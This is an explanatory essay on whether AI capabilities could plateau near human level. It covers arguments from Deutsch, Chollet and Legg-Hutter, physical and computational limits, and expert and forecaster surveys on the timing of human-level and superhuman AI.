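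Patel asks whether the lowest-scoring group in a national literacy survey, about a fifth of American adults, could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that they could have, if they had wanted to and had learned the necessary culture, because the differences between people lie in the mind's software. Patel considers this hard to reconcile with the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch replies that parents may treat the twins alike in ways that nobody has measured.

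Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. This guess greatly weakens his conclusion as a claim about ceilings. If an ape's brain has the same range as Einstein's, two minds can have the same range and still differ enormously in what they achieve. Even if Deutsch is right, an AI could be as far ahead of us as we are of apes.

### What speed and copying would add up to

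If Deutsch is right, AI's advantages are limited to speed and memory. The speed advantage depends on how many steps a computer needs for each step in a brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, supposes that one neural signal takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. Because neurons fire about a hundred times a second and transistors switch billions of times, a machine would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

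That figure is what physics permits, and current systems are far from it. The H100 chip in the earlier example could write at most 48 tokens a second for one user, perhaps seven times the rate at which people take in language, which is five words a second. Most of the theoretical advantage is lost because the chip has to wait for data from its memory.

Copying may matter more, because each copy of an AI is fully trained from the start. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that combine their memories every hour, so each knows what the others have learned. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient, although they would have the same blind spots.

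Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so about ten times faster. Even if no AI ever became better than a human expert, 50,000 copies of an expert-level system running at ten times human speed would do 500,000 years of work in one year, as much as 50,000 people do in a decade. If each copy needed 20 kilowatts at human speed, and power rose in proportion to speed, they would use 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

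The calculation counts only the quantity of work, and a group can waste most of that through poor coordination. Still, it explains why Genewein and colleagues add a condition to their forecast. They write that "it is unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near human intelligence", at least if one counts collectives and organisations of AI systems. They are less definite about individual systems, and they think current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

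A fast or numerous population of AI systems might also design more intelligent successors. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, calls this indirect reach. Each form of superintelligence is better at some tasks than others, but any of them could eventually build the rest. AI systems that were only faster than humans would then eventually lead to systems that also think better, unless the quality of thought has its own ceiling.

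### Chollet's ball

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a given range of tasks, taking into account what it already knows. A chess engine that needed millions of games to become strong may therefore be less intelligent than a child who learns from ten. On this definition, intelligence also depends on the environment, because a mind that learns quickly in one kind of world may learn slowly in another.

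Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is almost perfectly round. He believes people are already near that point. He accepts that machines have better memory and speed, but says people can get most of the benefit from tools.

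People do learn from remarkably few examples. Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. He claims that AlphaZero needed no more than that, but his figures, 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions each, come to 400 million positions, or about 4 million games at 100 moves each. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number, 4.9 million. In Go at least, these programs needed about a hundred times as many games as a professional.

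A human score on a test that people designed can't show how close people are to the optimum, because it doesn't measure how much more a better learner could extract from the same examples. Chollet's test of reasoning, ARC, consists of puzzles that a solver must work out from a few examples. Towell cites a human score of about 85% and much lower scores for AI. AI systems have since reached about 98% on the original version, but after far more training than any person gets, so their scores alone don't measure efficiency.

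Towell's main objection concerns working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only a few at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all 500. His example is protein structure, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. Biologists had computers and databases for decades before AlphaFold made accurate prediction possible. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is one of our tools, but then his claim would no longer imply a limit on what AI can do.

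Towell also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that people must be far from optimal on some problems, because no method does best on every possible problem. This argument is weaker because the theorem weights all possible problems equally, including endless meaningless ones. It doesn't establish that people are far from optimal on problems anyone cares about.

If people are near Chollet's bound, machines could learn only about as efficiently as we do, but they could still become more capable. The skill a mind acquires also depends on how much it experiences. Two equally efficient learners would end up with very different skills if one had a single lifetime of experience and the other had a thousand.

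### A scale with no mark at human level

Computer scientists have a formal definition of the best possible learner. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now among the researchers behind Genewein and colleagues' report, proposed to score an agent by its average performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

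Hutter's AIXI agent has the highest score by definition. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, giving simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it rules out or downgrades the environments that fit badly, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across those that remain. It explores only when the information is likely to be useful later, without a separate rule for curiosity.

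The formula doesn't refer to people. A human would score somewhere between zero and AIXI's score, and nothing about the scale makes that point special. This supports the view that human level is an arbitrary point on a continuum. But because the scale has a maximum, it is also compatible with Chollet's view that people are already near the top. Nobody has measured where humans fall on it.

The score cannot be computed exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which programs eventually finish, and no program can determine that in every case. AIXI is incomputable for a similar reason. Researchers can write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simple versions need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal step in intelligence. AIXI therefore marks the upper end of the scale but does not show how close a machine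 that people could build would come to it.

The weighting is also a problem because a gain in a 20-bit environment changes the score a thousand times less than the same gain in a 10-bit one. An agent could therefore become far better at something as complicated as medicine and barely raise its score. The weights also depend partly on the programming language used to measure length. Genewein and colleagues say they use the score only as a guide to what intelligence means as the range of tasks grows. They add that there are some theoretical reasons to think current methods could reach superintelligence, but that these are incomplete and inconclusive.

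### Physical limits far above the brain

Some limits apply to minds of any design. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and relativity, is the most information that a given mass can process per second. For each kilogram it equals c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and, by Cannell's figures, performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the limit for the same mass is about 10³⁶ times as high.

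The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a region of given size and energy, is also far off. For an object with the mass and radius of a brain, it allows about 4 × 10⁴² bits, while Cannell estimates that our synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. No engineer knows how to build anything close to either limit, and chips will reach practical limits much sooner.

The speed of light matters at more ordinary sizes because it limits how quickly the parts of a large system can work together. A fast nerve signal crosses a brain in about a millisecond. A signal in optical fibre, which travels at about 70% of the speed of light in a vacuum, crosses a data centre one kilometre wide about 200 times as quickly, but takes about 95 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. A planet-wide AI would therefore be less closely integrated than a brain and would have to work more like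 an organisation, with fast local groups that exchange results.

### Limits close to human level

Other limits can keep even a very powerful AI close to human performance on particular tasks. The travelling salesman problem, for instance, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With the classic method that guarantees the best answer, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster than today's could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Most computer scientists expect that no method can solve every case much faster, though nobody has proved this.

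Such results usually concern the worst case and an exact answer. Programs already find routes through thousands of cities that are very close to the shortest, and a delivery company has little use for the last fraction of a percent. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about computational hardness in general. Hardness restricts AI tightly where only an exact solution will do, as may be true of codebreaking, but much less where a good approximation is enough.

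Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so each doubling of the precision with which the starting conditions are measured extends a forecast by only a fixed amount of time. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster can find better models or better places to put instruments, but can't recover information that nobody measured. The best possible forecaster may therefore be only modestly better than the best human at predicting long-range weather, and perhaps some political events.

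Slow experiments affect the widest range of work, but they limit the speed of progress more than its final level. Genewein and colleagues say that the known limits do not settle whether superintelligence could cure ageing. Proving that a treatment adds 20 years to human life might still take decades.

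## What experts and forecasters expect

Known physical limits leave a very wide range of levels at which AI could stop improving. AI researchers might be able to narrow that range, but most surveys just ask them when AI will reach human level. Only a few ask how far it would go after that, or whether current methods can get it there.

### Thirty years after human level

In the expert survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years later.

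In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then estimated the chance of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty. A note in the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

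*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the median answers to one question across three editions of a survey. Only some participants in each edition received the question.

| Edition | Answers | Vastly better within 2 years | Vastly better within 30 years | Even odds of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 214 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2060 |
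| 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

The typical respondent therefore thought AI would probably go far beyond people, but over decades rather than months. The other 40% covers a plateau at human level, but also AI that is still improving slowly after thirty years and AI that is vastly better than people at most professions but not all.

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents had answered it in December 2024. The survey's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved earlier again, to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

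Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which respondents expected human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, but their answers about what would follow hardly changed. They may have come to expect faster progress without changing their views about how far it would eventually go. Or they may have had no firm view about what would follow and given a round number each time.

thezvi goes too far in *AI Impacts Survey* by arguing that the wait should be zero years because a machine that can do everything better than people is already vastly better. It could be only slightly better at everything. But the question's note about cost creates a similar problem, because high-level machine intelligence is by definition cheaper than human workers. If the cost of running it then fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI workloads today, it would cost less than a sixteenth of a human wage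 after two years and less than a thousandth after five. Anyone who expected that trend to continue and took the note literally should have given answers much higher than 10% and 60%. Most respondents were probably thinking of ability rather than cost, which makes their answers more relevant to whether AI capabilities will reach a ceiling.

Other respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once human-level AI exists. Their median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These estimates are compatible with the lower ones for vastly better AI, since many expert-level systems working together could speed up research.

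A third group assessed the argument that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first edition of the survey, reports that 50% of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being right. In 2023, 53% did.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds almost the same as doing every task. In its newest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

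Grace and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence that even the combined answers may be inaccurate. The published survey has only one wording for the question about vastly better machines, so nobody knows how much different wording would change the 60%.

The sample also raises doubts. In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and about 10% of 19,874 did in the newest edition. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits. Researchers at these companies know the most about the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in continued progress.

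### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, published a survey in March 2025 with a panel's report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij's summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

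The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. According to the article, the 24 researchers on the panel found that existing systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack people's structured memory for events.

The 76% is therefore a judgement about a set of methods at one time. A respondent could think those methods inadequate and still expect someone to find better ones within a few years. Which methods counted as current is also unclear, because the first reasoning model came out while the panel was at work.

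Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of a small October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey distinguishes doubts about the methods for reaching AGI from doubts about the goal itself. AGI here meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Answer | Share |
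|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI cannot be built | 3.9% |

(The first three rows are answers to one question and the last two to another.)

With so few respondents, chance could shift the largest figure by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The two surveys also used different questions and samples, so the difference between 76% and 52% does not show that researchers have changed their minds. But the gap between 52% and 4% is far too large to be due to chance, and it reflects that many researchers doubt today's methods will reach human level while very few think no method will.

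The researchers' opinions varied more on superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI considerably better than the best human experts across many fields. About 6% thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

### Official scenarios and the Stanford panel

Governments have mostly received ranges of possible outcomes rather than forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by the British government, covers outcomes for 2030 from a plateau to rapid acceleration. It synthesises existing research and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also prepared several scenarios for 2030. Ranges this wide are useful for contingency planning, but they can hardly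 turn out wrong and give little indication of which outcome is most likely.

Stanford's AI100 panel concluded that scaling is running short of data and becoming too expensive. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Constantin reports that the panel also warned that "AI is not yet paying its way." Investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, but the panel found no sign of AI's benefits in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

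This warning bears on whether AI progress will slow, because higher spending is the largest source of growth in compute. It is consistent with the fast growth in AI companies' revenue, since customers can pay for a product for several years before it makes them more profitable. If their profits never rise, customers will eventually spend less. Ord expects a slowdown from 2027 for related reasons. Neither forecast implies a ceiling near human level. The Stanford panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

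### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 20% is close to a probability that AI will stay below that level for the rest of the century. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

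These experts give at most a 20% chance that a technical ceiling will keep AI below human level this century. Some of the remaining 20% must cover wars, bans and disagreement about whether a given system qualifies.

Such figures are easy to misread. In another LEAP question, the institute asked panellists which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. It first reported a 23% probability for the "rapid" scenario, but corrected the wording after readers objected. *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will choose that scenario. An expert would give the same answer whether they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it or saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

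The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts were:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have usually been 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put Mythos at roughly 3 to 4 hours at 80%. AI had therefore probably reached the level the panel expected for December more than seven months early. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a work week, the same ratio gives 7 to 10 hours at 80%, close to the median expert's forecast for 2030. That estimate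 depends on a second-hand figure and a ratio from older models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, and that the public expected even less than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

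AI Impacts' respondents have made similar mistakes. In autumn 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. One early success does not refute a forecast that allowed some chance of it, but an error this large is hard to attribute to bad luck.

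Forecasts of acceleration may also prove too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. About fourteen months later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The comparison is loose, since METR studied a single company and measured progress differently.

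### What a record on dates says about ceilings

People who underestimated the speed of AI progress have not necessarily underestimated its ceiling. Suppose a forecaster had expected the time horizon in the logistic example to double every eight months, when it actually doubled every four. After a year, the forecast would be 2.8 hours. The true value would be about 8 hours whether the ceiling was 100 hours or 10,000, so one could learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the size of the error.

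The record of predicted ceilings is also one-sided for as long as AI keeps improving. A 2024 prediction that time horizons would stop at 2 hours has already been proved wrong, but nobody can yet refute a prediction that they would reach a million hours. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain only ceilings that were too low, whether the true ceiling is just ahead or extremely far away. The record of early predictions that the trends in solar power and birth rates would bend has the same bias.

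A missed date is evidence about the ceiling on AI capabilities if the forecaster gave a reason for it. The AAAI panel said that existing systems lack continuous learning. If models complete month-long projects without it, its absence was not the barrier it seemed to be, and other predictions that rely on that barrier become less credible. If progress on long projects stops while other skills improve, the panel's diagnosis gains support. A date given without a reason, such as 2042 or 2050, can't be tested this way, because a forecaster who misses it may have been wrong about chips, money, algorithms or the difficulty of the task.
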